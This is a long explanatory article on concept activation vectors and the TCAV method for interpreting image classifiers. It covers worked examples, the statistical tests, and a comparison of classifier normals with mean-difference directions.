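# Concept activation vectors: directions for human concepts in neural network activations, from TCAV to mean-difference methods

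## What is a concept activation vector?

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a neural network that represents a human concept, such as stripes, the colour red, or a ruler next to a mole in a medical photograph. To find one, a researcher runs two sets of examples through the network, one that shows the concept and a comparison set chosen without regard to it, and compares the numbers that a hidden layer produces for each set.

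*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "concept activation vector" (CAV) and a test called TCAV, which uses the vector to measure how much a classifier's output depends on the concept. At the time, image classifiers were usually explained with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected the output for one picture. The viewer still has to guess whether the colour, shape or texture of those pixels mattered. With a CAV, the user chooses a concept after the network is trained and supplies examples of it. The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's classes, and the network doesn't have to be retrained.

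### A layer as a space

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. A hidden layer, meaning one between the input and the final output, produces a list of numbers for each input, called the input's activation at that layer. Two numbers give the position of a point on a sheet of paper, and three give the position of a point in a room. In the same way, a longer list gives the position of a point in a space with more dimensions.

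Real lists are very long. A layer in an image network usually outputs a grid with many channels at each position, and the CAV procedure flattens this grid into one list. In Inception v3, a Google image classifier, the last layers before the output give 8 × 8 × 2,048 = 131,072 numbers per image, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a Cambridge master's thesis (Martin, 2019). *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports more than one million numbers per image for some recent image models.

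Choosing a layer cuts the network in two. Write $g$ for everything up to and including that layer and $h$ for everything after it, so that the whole network is $f(x) = h(g(x))$. The first part turns an image $x$ into a point, and the second part turns the point into scores, one per class. Each score is a logit, the raw number before any final step that converts scores into probabilities. (The letters vary. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, use $h$ for the first part and $g$ for the second.)

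The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (3, 1) · (2, 4) = 6 + 4 = 10. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself. Dividing a vector by its length gives a unit vector, which has the same direction and a length of 1. The dot product of two unit vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A hyperplane is a flat boundary that divides a space in two, like a line across a page or a wall across a room, and its normal is the direction at right angles to it.

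The gradient of a logit is also a list, with one entry for each number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which the logit changes when that number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. The dot product of the gradient with a unit vector is therefore the rate at which the logit changes when the activation moves slightly in that vector's direction. When the unit vector is a CAV, this rate is the class's sensitivity to the concept for that input.

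### Two definitions

Both ways of computing a CAV start from a concept set and a random set. The concept set can be small. Kim and colleagues ran some experiments with 30 images from a search engine. The researcher passes both sets through $g$ to get two groups of points.

- A classifier CAV is the normal to a linear boundary between the clouds. A linear classifier computes $w \cdot a + b$ for an activation $a$ and assigns the input to the concept set when the result is positive. Training picks the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. The boundary is the hyperplane where the result equals zero, its normal on the concept side is $w$, and $w$ is the CAV.
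- A mean-difference CAV is the average activation of the concept set minus the average activation of the random set, $\bar{a}_{\text{concept}} - \bar{a}_{\text{random}}$. It needs no training.

Kim and colleagues used the classifier. Their original code defaults to a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Wenkmann and Garreau credit the difference of means to Martin. Kim and colleagues also describe a CAV more loosely, as "simply a vector in the direction of the values" of the concept's examples, which fits both the classifier and the difference of means.

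The mean-difference version can be calculated by hand for an imaginary layer with two numbers per input. In this example, two concept images have activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two random images have (1, 1) and (1, 3). The concept mean is (4, 1), the random mean is (1, 2), and the difference is (3, −1). Dividing the difference by its length, √10 or about 3.16, gives a unit vector of about (0.95, −0.32). The dot products with this vector are 2.53 and 4.43 for the concept images and 0.63 and 0 for the random ones, so the concept images lie further along it.

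An SVM trained on the same four points draws a vertical line halfway between (3, 1) and (1, 1), the closest points of the two sets, so its CAV is the line's normal, (1, 0). The two CAVs are about 18 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.95, even though both separate the four images perfectly.

### Why expect a direction at all?

This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the resulting vector means anything, since any two sets of images will have different mean activations. Kim and colleagues point out that even a randomly chosen "concept" set yields a CAV. The hope that some CAVs are meaningful rests on earlier findings about how networks use their activation spaces.

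The most famous of these concerns words. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) trained a neural network on 320 million words of broadcast news to predict the next word, then examined the vector it had learned for each word. The network was not explicitly taught grammar or gender, but pairs of words with the same relation had roughly the same offset between their vectors. For example, "apple" minus "apples" is close to "car" minus "cars". Analogies can therefore be solved by arithmetic. If you subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and add the vector for "woman", the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result is "queen".

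The regularity is loose. On 8,000 grammatical analogies, the best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time, which is still far better than guessing, which succeeds a fraction of a percent of the time. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, mention that they discard the words in the question before searching for the nearest word, so the result could be closer to "king" than to "queen" and still count as a success. The analogies are still directly related to CAVs, because "woman" minus "man" is a mean-difference vector with one example in each set.

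For image networks, the evidence came from linear probes. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a layer's activations while the network itself stays fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They put a probe after each block of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, and had each probe predict the image's class. The error fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, with a decrease at every block but one.

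A later layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer before it, but Alain and Bengio argue that the network makes the information more convenient to use. Information that was tangled in early layers becomes separable by a flat boundary, even though training directly pushes for this only at the last layer. They also note that probes would work with labels other than the network's own classes. If a probe is trained with the labels "striped" and "random", its weight vector is a classifier CAV.

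Kim and colleagues cited both lines of work. Elhage, Hume and colleagues later made a fuller argument in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their linear representation hypothesis holds that a network stores each feature of the input as a direction, and that an activation is a sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present. They argue that this suits neural networks because most of a network's computation is linear, and a unit in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step.

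A space with $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues propose that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, the features interfere: when one is active, others appear slightly active too. This interference is tolerable if most features are absent from most inputs.

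They demonstrated the effect by training small networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

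The hypothesis gives a good reason to look for directions, but only a weak reason to trust any particular one. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones. They also leave the definition of a feature open and deliberately allow for features that no human would recognise. So even if the hypothesis is right, the network's features may not match human concepts. For example, "striped" might have its own direction while "looks like a chief executive" is a blend of several, and the CAV method returns one vector in either case.

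### Readable from the layer, or used by the model?

A CAV can provide evidence on two separate questions, as Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) state in *α-TCAV*. The accuracy of the classifier that separates concept activations from random ones is evidence of whether the layer encodes the concept. Testing whether the model uses the concept for its prediction requires the sensitivities, which TCAV summarizes as a score, the fraction of a class's inputs with positive sensitivity.

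A concept can be readable from the activations even when the output doesn't depend on it, as the four-point example shows. Suppose the rest of the network computes its logit from the second number alone, so that the gradient is (0, 1) everywhere. The classifier CAV, (1, 0), separates the concept images perfectly, but its sensitivity is exactly zero. The mean-difference CAV gives a sensitivity of −0.32, which would suggest that the concept slightly lowers the score. The minus sign comes entirely from one random image, at (1, 3), which raises the random mean. Four points are too few to tell whether this effect would vanish with more random images or whether images with the concept really do have lower second numbers.

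A successful probe doesn't establish that the network learned anything about the probe's target. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small network for recognising handwritten digits before any training, and the probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% across layers with random weights. A probe can also fit its training images merely because the layer has many more dimensions than there are images. Schmalwasser and colleagues use 60 concept images and 60 random ones in layers that can have 100,352 dimensions, where some hyperplane will almost always separate the 120 images under any labelling, even a meaningless one. Accuracy is therefore meaningful only on images kept out of training.

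Poor separation is also ambiguous, because it shows only that a flat boundary failed on these examples. Schmalwasser and colleagues, following Kim and colleagues, take it to mean that the model has not sufficiently learned the concept. But the layer might instead represent the concept in a curved arrangement that no single vector can express.

Alain and Bengio published linear probes in 2016. Kim and colleagues released CAVs and TCAV in November 2017, and their paper appeared in the 2018 proceedings of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Martin's difference of means followed in August 2019. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues introduced PatternCAV in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), and Elhage and colleagues published their superposition paper the same year. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, researchers were adding concept vectors to the activations of language models by 2023 to steer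 their output. *Explaining Explainability*, by Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), examined the limits of CAVs. FastCAV appeared in 2025, as did Wenkmann and Garreau's analysis of variability, and α-TCAV followed in May 2026.

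## How does TCAV turn a concept vector into a claim about a model?

TCAV, short for Testing with CAVs, measures the fraction of images in a class for which a small step along the CAV would raise that class's score. Kim and colleagues give the example of testing whether stripes matter when a network classifies pictures as zebras. The test requires the trained network, pictures of striped things, random pictures and pictures of zebras.

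### From example images to a score

The user starts by choosing a concept $C$, a class $k$ and a hidden layer. If the concept is stripes and the class is zebra, the concept images can show other striped things instead of zebras. Kim and colleagues took most of their concept images from labelled datasets and a search engine. For colours, they generated 500 pictures by choosing random colour-channel values. In the textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts*, Li describes an example with 50 images per set and advises using more. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for Captum, a library of explanation tools, has 120 images for each of its three texture concepts. Random images are much easier to find because nobody has to label them.

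The user then runs both sets through $g$, the part of the network up to the chosen layer, records the flattened activations and trains a linear classifier on them. Give each concept activation the label $y = +1$ and each random activation the label $y = -1$. A linear support vector machine looks for the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i (w \cdot a_i + b)\bigr) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

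The sum penalises every activation $a_i$ that lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The last term keeps the weights small, and the user sets its strength, $\lambda$. Logistic regression, a common alternative, models the probability that an activation belongs to the concept set as $1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)})$ and picks the weights that make the observed labels most likely, usually with a similar penalty on large weights.

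In both cases the CAV is the weight vector divided by its length:

$$v_C = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

The offset $b$ plays no further part, because it moves the boundary without turning it.

The concept images have now done their job, and the user turns to the zebra pictures. For each one, TCAV computes the sensitivity of the zebra logit to the concept:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(g(x) + \epsilon v_C) - h_k(g(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(g(x)) \cdot v_C .$$

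Here $h_k$ is the output of $h$ for class $k$. The fraction is the change in the logit per unit of step, for a tiny step of size $\epsilon$ along the CAV. The expression on the right gives the same number without taking any steps. As Li explains, the gradient points in the direction in which the logit rises fastest, so the sensitivity is positive if the angle between the CAV and the gradient is less than 90 degrees and negative if it is more.

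TCAV takes this step in the layer's activations and never adds stripes to the photograph. A point slightly further along the CAV may not correspond to any possible picture.

The last step is to count. If $X_k$ is the set of inputs with label $k$, the TCAV score is

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{\lvert \{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\} \rvert}{\lvert X_k \rvert}.$$

### One score by hand

Take an imaginary layer with two numbers per input and the CAV (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Five zebra pictures have the following gradients:

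| Picture | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 |
| 5 | (−1, −1) | −0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4 |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

The score does not depend on how large the sensitivities are. Their average in this example is only 0.04, because the fifth picture nearly cancels the three positive ones. If the fifth picture's gradient were (−10, −10), the average would fall to −2.48, but the score would still be 0.6. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that accounts for magnitude, and Captum offers both a sign count and a magnitude-based version.

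A score of 1 means that a small step along the CAV would raise the class's logit for every picture in the class, and a score of 0 means that it would raise it for none. The score measures how consistent the effect is across the class, not how large it is. Wenkmann and Garreau write that a low score indicates a strong negative effect, but a concept that lowers every logit by a millionth also scores 0. They take a score near 0.5 to imply no consistent effect, which can mean that the concept hardly matters, or that it matters a lot but raises the logit for half of the pictures and lowers it for the other half.

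A sensitivity of zero doesn't count as positive, so if the network ignores the concept completely and every sensitivity is zero, the score is 0 rather than 0.5.

The sensitivities are also local. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes TCAV as replacing the second part of the network with a linear approximation, separately for each input. The approximation works well for small steps but may be badly wrong for large ones. Suppose the zebra logit rises with the amount of stripes up to a certain level and then stays flat, and typical zebra pictures are well past that level. Their sensitivities would be zero and TCAV would give stripes a score of 0, even though removing the stripes would make the logit fall sharply.

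Another limitation is that the formula uses only one logit at a time. A step that raises the zebra logit by 1 and the horse logit by 2 gives a positive sensitivity for "zebra", even though it makes "zebra" less likely relative to "horse". In an earlier version of their paper, Kim and colleagues used a measure that partly avoids both problems. They added the CAV itself to the activation, a step of finite size, and counted how often the class probability went up. The final version replaced this with the derivative of the logit.

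### Guarding against meaningless vectors

Even a CAV trained on random images can produce a high score. In their earlier version, Kim and colleagues trained CAVs with random images in both sets and often found that adding the vector raised the probability of "zebra" for a large share of pictures. Their explanation is that some directions in the layer are closely aligned with zebras, and a random direction will usually have a small but non-zero component along them. Because the score counts only the sign of each change and ignores its size, a small component can be enough to produce a high score.

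In many classifiers, the logit is a linear function of the last hidden layer's activation. The gradient at that layer is then the same for every picture, so the sensitivity to a given direction is also the same for every picture. The direction's score is therefore exactly 0 or 1, whether or not the direction means anything.

Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time. A meaningful concept should give similar scores across the runs. They check this with a two-sided t-test, a standard test of whether the mean of a sample differs from a given value in either direction. With $n$ runs whose scores have mean $\bar{T}$ and standard deviation $s$, the test computes

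$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s / \sqrt{n}} .$$

The p-value is the probability of getting a $t$ at least this far from zero if the true mean were 0.5. Kim and colleagues call the concept significantly related to the class if the p-value is below $\alpha/m$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen error rate and $m$ is 2. Dividing by $m$ is the Bonferroni correction, which compensates for the greater chance of a false positive when running several tests. With the usual $\alpha$ of 0.05, the p-value has to be below 0.025.

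For example, ten runs with a mean score of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2 give a $t$ of 3.16 and a p-value of about 0.01, which passes. With 500 runs and the same standard deviation, a mean of 0.53 also passes. A "significant" result therefore means that the average score is reliably different from 0.5, though the difference may be small.

In practice, people run the test in different ways:

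- Li recommends at least ten random sets and compares the concept's scores with the scores of CAVs trained on random images alone, instead of with 0.5. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the same comparison. It is close to what Kim and colleagues did in their earlier version, where they trained 50 to 100 CAVs for "striped" and compared their mean with that of random CAVs.
- Li also sets $m$ to the number of concepts that the user is testing. A fixed $m$ of 2 is lenient for a paper that reports many combinations of concept, class and layer.
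- According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the official implementation reports the mean score over several runs, each with its own separate batch of random images.
- The example call on the page of the software package that Kim and colleagues released uses only two random runs, which is too few to estimate how much the scores vary.

The test caught some plausible-looking mistakes. In the earlier version, a "lace-like" texture scored highly for zebras, but the comparison with random CAVs removed it. In the final version, "dotted" scored highly for zebras in one layer but failed the test. Later work on stability disputes what the test establishes and criticizes the score for jumping suddenly when a sensitivity crosses zero.

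### Relative CAVs

Passing the test doesn't show that the network distinguishes the concept from similar ones. Li gives an example from the TCAV software that uses Inception v3, 50 images per set and ten random sets. Both "striped" and "zigzagged" passed the test for zebras, but "dotted" didn't. The network may use zigzags to recognize zebras, or the CAVs for stripes and zigzags may point in similar directions, so that whatever raises one sensitivity also raises the other. Kim and colleagues say this kind of overlap is natural between related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair.

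TCAV's solution is to train the classifier on two concept sets, with no random set. The normal to the decision boundary is then a relative CAV, $v_{C,D}$, which points from concept $D$ towards concept $C$. With more than two concepts, the comparison set is the union of the others. For stripes, for example, it might contain dotted and meshed textures.

Mean-difference CAVs give the simplest example, because the random mean cancels out and the relative CAV is one concept's vector minus the other's. Suppose "striped" is (1, 0), "zigzagged" is (0.8, 0.6), and the gradient for a zebra picture is (1, 0.5). The two sensitivities are 1 and 1.1, so both concepts count as positive for this picture. The relative vector is (0.2, −0.6), and its dot product with the gradient is −0.1 before dividing by the vector's length. A step from zigzagged towards striped would therefore slightly lower the logit, which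 can't be inferred from the signs of the two separate sensitivities.

Swapping the two concepts in a relative CAV reverses the vector, so the score of $C$ relative to $D$ and the score of $D$ relative to $C$ add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. One of them will look important even if the network uses neither. $C$ can also score high relative to $D$ when both concepts lower the logit, if $D$ lowers it more. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their experiments, including those on zebras and eye disease, so those scores depend on which alternative concepts they included.

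### Do the vectors match their names?

Before interpreting any scores, Kim and colleagues looked for evidence that the CAVs had captured the intended concepts. In one check, they took pictures not used in training and sorted them by the cosine similarity between their activations and a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" CAV, the top three were pinstripes, which Kim and colleagues connect to the suits and ties that chief executives wear. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a "model women" CAV, the top three all showed women wearing neckties. Among pictures of corgis, the ones most similar to the "striped" CAV contained striped objects, such as vertical blinds in the background.

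They also used DeepDream, a technique that starts from a random image and repeatedly changes its pixels to push the activation further in a chosen direction. With the CAVs for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies, it produced recognisable knitting and dog faces. Textures were clearest in a middle layer and harder to recognise in later ones. The images for "zebra" also contained textures that suggested water, trees and grass. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the backgrounds of the zebra pictures in the training data. Another possible cause is that the pictures used to define the concept had the same backgrounds.

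Both checks are qualitative, since a person decides whether an image looks like knitting. Passing them makes it likely that a vector is related to the concept it is named after, but the vector can still encode a good deal besides that concept.

The accuracy of the linear classifiers on held-out images provided a more quantitative check. The test set was one third the size of the training set. Accuracy was high in every layer for colours, but for more abstract concepts, such as objects and people, it was lower in the early layers and rose towards the output. This agrees with earlier findings that networks detect simple features first and combine them into more complex ones. As with any probe, high accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

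### Results on GoogLeNet and Inception v3

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, using CAVs from all layers of GoogLeNet and some layers of Inception v3. None of the concepts were class labels in either network.

Several results matched common sense. Red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. For the class "dumbbell", "arms" came out as more important than the other concepts tested, with just 30 pictures per concept. Researchers had already noticed that DeepDream images of dumbbells tended to include an arm holding the weight, and TCAV quantified the association.

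Other results suggested social biases in the data. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither network had gender labels. The concepts for East Asian and African people were important for "ping-pong ball", which Mucsányi and colleagues interpret as a bias towards the ethnicity of the players in the pictures. The race concepts had more influence in layers near the output, while stripes influenced the zebra class in earlier layers.

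The earlier version reports a few stranger findings. "Baby" was important for "school bus", and the paper notes that some of the school bus pictures show young children riding the bus or standing in front of it. "Red" was important for "cucumber", which the paper attributes to tomatoes and other red vegetables in the same pictures. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the scores, and the paper doesn't test them, for instance by retraining the network without the tomatoes. The same is true of Mucsányi and colleagues' explanation for why green, as well as red, was important for fire engines. They read this as a bias towards countries with red and green fire engines, but green surroundings could produce the same score.

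More generally, Mucsányi and colleagues warn against confirmation bias in evaluating explanations, by which they mean checking an explanation against what people expect instead of what the model does. People recognise zebras by their stripes, but a network might not, and a finding that stripes matter would match our expectations whether or not the method works. The surprising findings don't have this weakness, but nobody knows the right answer for them either. A proper test of TCAV needs a network where the answer is known in advance.

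### Pictures with captions

Kim and colleagues tried to build such a network. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption into each one. At a noise level of 0, the caption always named the correct class. At a noise level of 0.3, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word instead. They trained four networks, each on data with a different noise level. A network can use the picture, the caption or both to identify the class, and captions are less useful when they are noisier.

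To find out how much each network depended on captions, they tested it on pictures without them. Accuracy would stay high only if the network could use the picture. They then made image CAVs from the pictures of each class and caption CAVs from captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels.

The TCAV scores closely followed the accuracies. For cabs, the image concept was more important than the caption concept in all four networks, which is consistent with their high accuracy on cabs without captions.

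This experiment is the best evidence in the paper that TCAV scores track what a network uses, because it compares the scores with the network's behaviour rather than with human expectations. But the paper describes its ground truth as approximate. High accuracy without captions shows that the picture is sufficient, but a network could still use the caption when there is one. Accuracy and the fraction of positive sensitivities also measure different things, so only their trends are comparable. A written word in a fixed style is an unusually clean concept, because its examples differ from other images in an obvious way. The result therefore gives weaker support for TCAV scores on a concept like "female", whose examples differ from random pictures in many ways at once.

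Kim and colleagues used the same networks to study saliency maps, which show the pixels that mattered most to a network. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them pictures with saliency maps from two of the four networks, those with noise levels of 0% and 100%. They made the maps with two different methods. Participants rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and how confident they were in their answers.

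People correctly identified the more important concept from the maps 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

This is a striking result about saliency maps, at least for these two methods and this task, but it isn't evidence that people understand TCAV better, because no participant saw a TCAV score. The paper compares ordinary people looking at saliency maps with its authors looking at their own TCAV scores. A fair comparison would have given TCAV scores to a second group of participants and asked them the same questions.

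### A model for diabetic eye disease

The final experiment used a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The model uses photographs of the retina to assign a level from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form). Doctors determine the level by looking for specific signs, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) or scars from earlier laser treatment. Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts and discussed the results with a medical expert.

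At level 4, the scores agreed with medical practice. They were high for the signs that doctors associate with that level and low for the others. At level 1, the scores sometimes differed from medical practice. One type of aneurysm scored relatively high, although doctors regard it as a sign of more advanced disease. Consistent with this, the model tended to mistakenly grade many level 1 cases as level 2. The expert said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight at level 1.

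Here a doctor learned something about the model from TCAV that she could connect to a known error and had an opinion about. This is roughly what Kim and colleagues hoped for when they designed a method for users without expertise in machine learning. But this is one case with one expert, and the link between the aneurysms and the misgraded patients is only a correlation. The researchers suggest that TCAV could help experts fix such errors, but they didn't test whether making the model less sensitive to aneurysms would improve its grades.

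## Why do a classifier's normal and the difference of means point in different directions?

For the four made-up images at (3, 1), (5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 3), the support vector machine's normal and the difference of means were 18 degrees apart. More images would not generally close this gap. The difference of means is the change in the average activation when the concept is present. A classifier's normal is the direction that best separates the two sets. This direction also depends on how activations vary for reasons unrelated to the concept.

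### Spread within each set

Subtracting the concept mean from every concept activation and the random mean from every random activation leaves the variation within each set. Images in the same set may differ, for example, in brightness, clutter or whether they show an animal. The within-class covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, summarises this variation. Its entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the average product of the deviations of the $j$-th and $k$-th numbers in the activation. The diagonal entries are variances, and an off-diagonal entry is positive if two numbers tend to rise and fall together. The variance of the activations along a unit vector $u$ is $u \cdot \Sigma u$.

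A distractor is variation that is unrelated to the concept but affects some of the same numbers in the activation. Suppose one number responds to both stripes and brightness, and another responds only to brightness. Brightness is then a distractor for stripes. A classifier can use the second number to correct the first for brightness, but this requires a non-zero weight on the second number, even though stripes don't affect it.

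### One family of vectors

Write $\delta$ for the difference of means. The Fisher discriminant, also known as linear discriminant analysis (LDA), is a classical classifier that looks for the $w$ with the largest gap between the two means relative to the spread:

$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)^2}{w \cdot \Sigma w}, \qquad \text{which is largest for } w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta .$$

The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks the directions in which activations vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little. If both sets follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no classifier makes fewer errors on average than the one that uses $\Sigma^{-1}$.

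Ridge regression treats the labels $y_i = \pm 1$ as numbers to predict and minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot a_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $(\Sigma_{\text{total}} + \lambda I)\,w \propto \delta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\Sigma_{\text{total}}$ is the covariance of all the activations together. If a share $p$ of the examples show the concept, then $\Sigma_{\text{total}} = \Sigma + p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top$. Multiplying the extra term by $w$ only produces a multiple of $\delta$, which can move to the right-hand side. This leaves

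$$w \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta .$$

With no penalty, ridge regression therefore gives the Fisher discriminant. When the penalty is very large, $\lambda I$ is much larger than $\Sigma$, so the vector turns towards $\delta$. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derive the large-penalty limit for sets of equal size. In their experiments on synthetic data, the error rate of heavily penalised ridge regression approaches that of the mean-difference CAV.

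Logistic regression and the SVM have no such closed formula, but each normal is proportional to a weighted mean of the concept activations minus a weighted mean of the random ones. In penalised logistic regression, an example's weight is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label, so borderline examples count most. In an SVM, examples safely beyond the margin have zero weight. In the four-point example, only (3, 1) and (1, 1) have any weight, so the SVM's normal points along (1, 0). If the penalty is very strong and the sets are the same size, the weights become equal and both methods return the ordinary difference of means. If the penalty is weak, the data are plentiful and both sets are normally distributed with the same covariance, logistic regression converges to the Fisher discriminant.

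All these directions are the same if the activations spread equally in every direction. In that case $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$, and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \delta/\sigma^2$ is a rescaled $\delta$. The Fisher and ridge vectors also point along $\delta$ if $\delta$ lies along a principal axis of the spread, but not otherwise.

In real layers, the user has to choose a penalty, and that choice affects where the classifier CAV points. A hundred images split into two sets vary around their set means in at most 98 dimensions, so in a layer with 131,072 activations the estimated $\Sigma$ has no inverse and the Fisher formula fails without a penalty.

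### A distractor worked by hand

Take a layer with two numbers and a concept that raises the first by 1 on average and leaves the second alone, so that $\delta = (1, 0)$. A distractor with variance 1 adds the same random amount to both numbers, and each number also has independent noise with variance 0.1. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\delta \propto (1.1,\, -1).$$

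The discriminant is about 42 degrees away from the difference of means. To see why, we can fix the first weight at 1 and vary the second, $w_2$. The gap between the two means stays at 1, because the means don't differ in the second number. The variance of the weighted sum is $1.1 + 2w_2 + 1.1w_2^2$, which falls from 1.1 at $w_2 = 0$ to 0.19 at $w_2 = -0.91$, because subtracting most of the second number removes most of the distractor.

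The discriminant classifies about 87% of inputs correctly, compared with 68% for the difference of means, if the distributions are normal, the sets are of equal size and the boundary is halfway between the means.

Now suppose the gradient of a class's logit is (0.2, 1) for every picture in the class. The sensitivity is +0.2 along $\delta$ and about −0.52 along the discriminant scaled to length 1, so the TCAV score is 1 with $\delta$ and 0 with the discriminant.

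In this example, the difference of means describes the effect of the concept. Adding the concept moves the activation by (1, 0) on average, which raises the logit by 0.2. A step along the discriminant also lowers the second number, which the concept does not change and which has five times as much influence on the logit as the first.

Ridge regression gives every direction in between:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Direction | Angle from $\delta$ | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
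|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | (1.1, −1) | 42° | 87% | −0.52 |
| 1 | (2.1, −1) | 25° | 79% | −0.25 |
| 10 | (11.1, −1) | 5° | 70% | +0.11 |
| very large (mean difference) | (1, 0) | 0° | 68% | +0.20 |

The sign changes at a penalty of 3.9. A user who tunes the penalty for accuracy, as seems natural, would choose the vector with the most misleading sensitivity.

### Filters and patterns

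Neuroscientists had already met this problem with linear classifiers trained on brain recordings, for instance to tell from scalp electrodes which hand a person is imagining moving. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained why a classifier's weights are not a reliable map of where the relevant brain activity occurs, although it is tempting to read them that way.

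Their simplest case has two channels. The first records the signal of interest plus a strong distractor, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the distractor. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). The weights are equally large, but only the first channel contains the signal. From two non-zero weights, we can infer only that at least one of the channels contains the signal. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

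The weights can be even more misleading. In another example, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the second channel carries no information about the class. Its correlation with the label in the simulated data is 0.04, compared with 0.83 for the first channel. The Fisher discriminant combines the two channels to reach a correlation of 0.92, but its weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one.

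Haufe and colleagues distinguish forward models from backward models. A forward model describes how a hidden signal $s$ produces the data, $x = as + \text{noise}$, where the vector $a$ is the signal's pattern. A backward model estimates the signal from the data, $\hat{s} = w \cdot x$, where the vector $w$ is a filter. Each entry of a pattern shows how strongly, and with which sign, the signal appears in one channel of the data, while the entries of a filter also depend on the noise that the filter has to cancel.

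For linear models, they give a formula that turns a filter into a pattern. With a single signal it is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_{\text{total}}\, w}{\operatorname{var}(\hat{s})} .$$

Multiplying the Fisher discriminant $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ by the total covariance $\Sigma_{\text{total}}$ gives a pattern that points along the difference of means $\delta$. The inverse covariance cancels because the product is $\delta$ plus a multiple of $\delta$. In the worked example, multiplying (1.1, −1) by $\Sigma$ gives (0.21, 0), which points along (1, 0). For a ridge classifier, the pattern points exactly along $\delta$ only without a penalty. A small penalty keeps it close to $\delta$, but a larger one can leave it far off. In the worked example, with sets of equal size, the pattern is about 29 degrees away from $\delta$ with a penalty of 1 and about 36 degrees away with a penalty of 10.

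Brain researchers still use this correction. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applies it to a speech decoder's weights to find which areas of the cortex contributed to the decoder's decisions. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies a version of it to SVM weights because correlations among the inputs can influence them.

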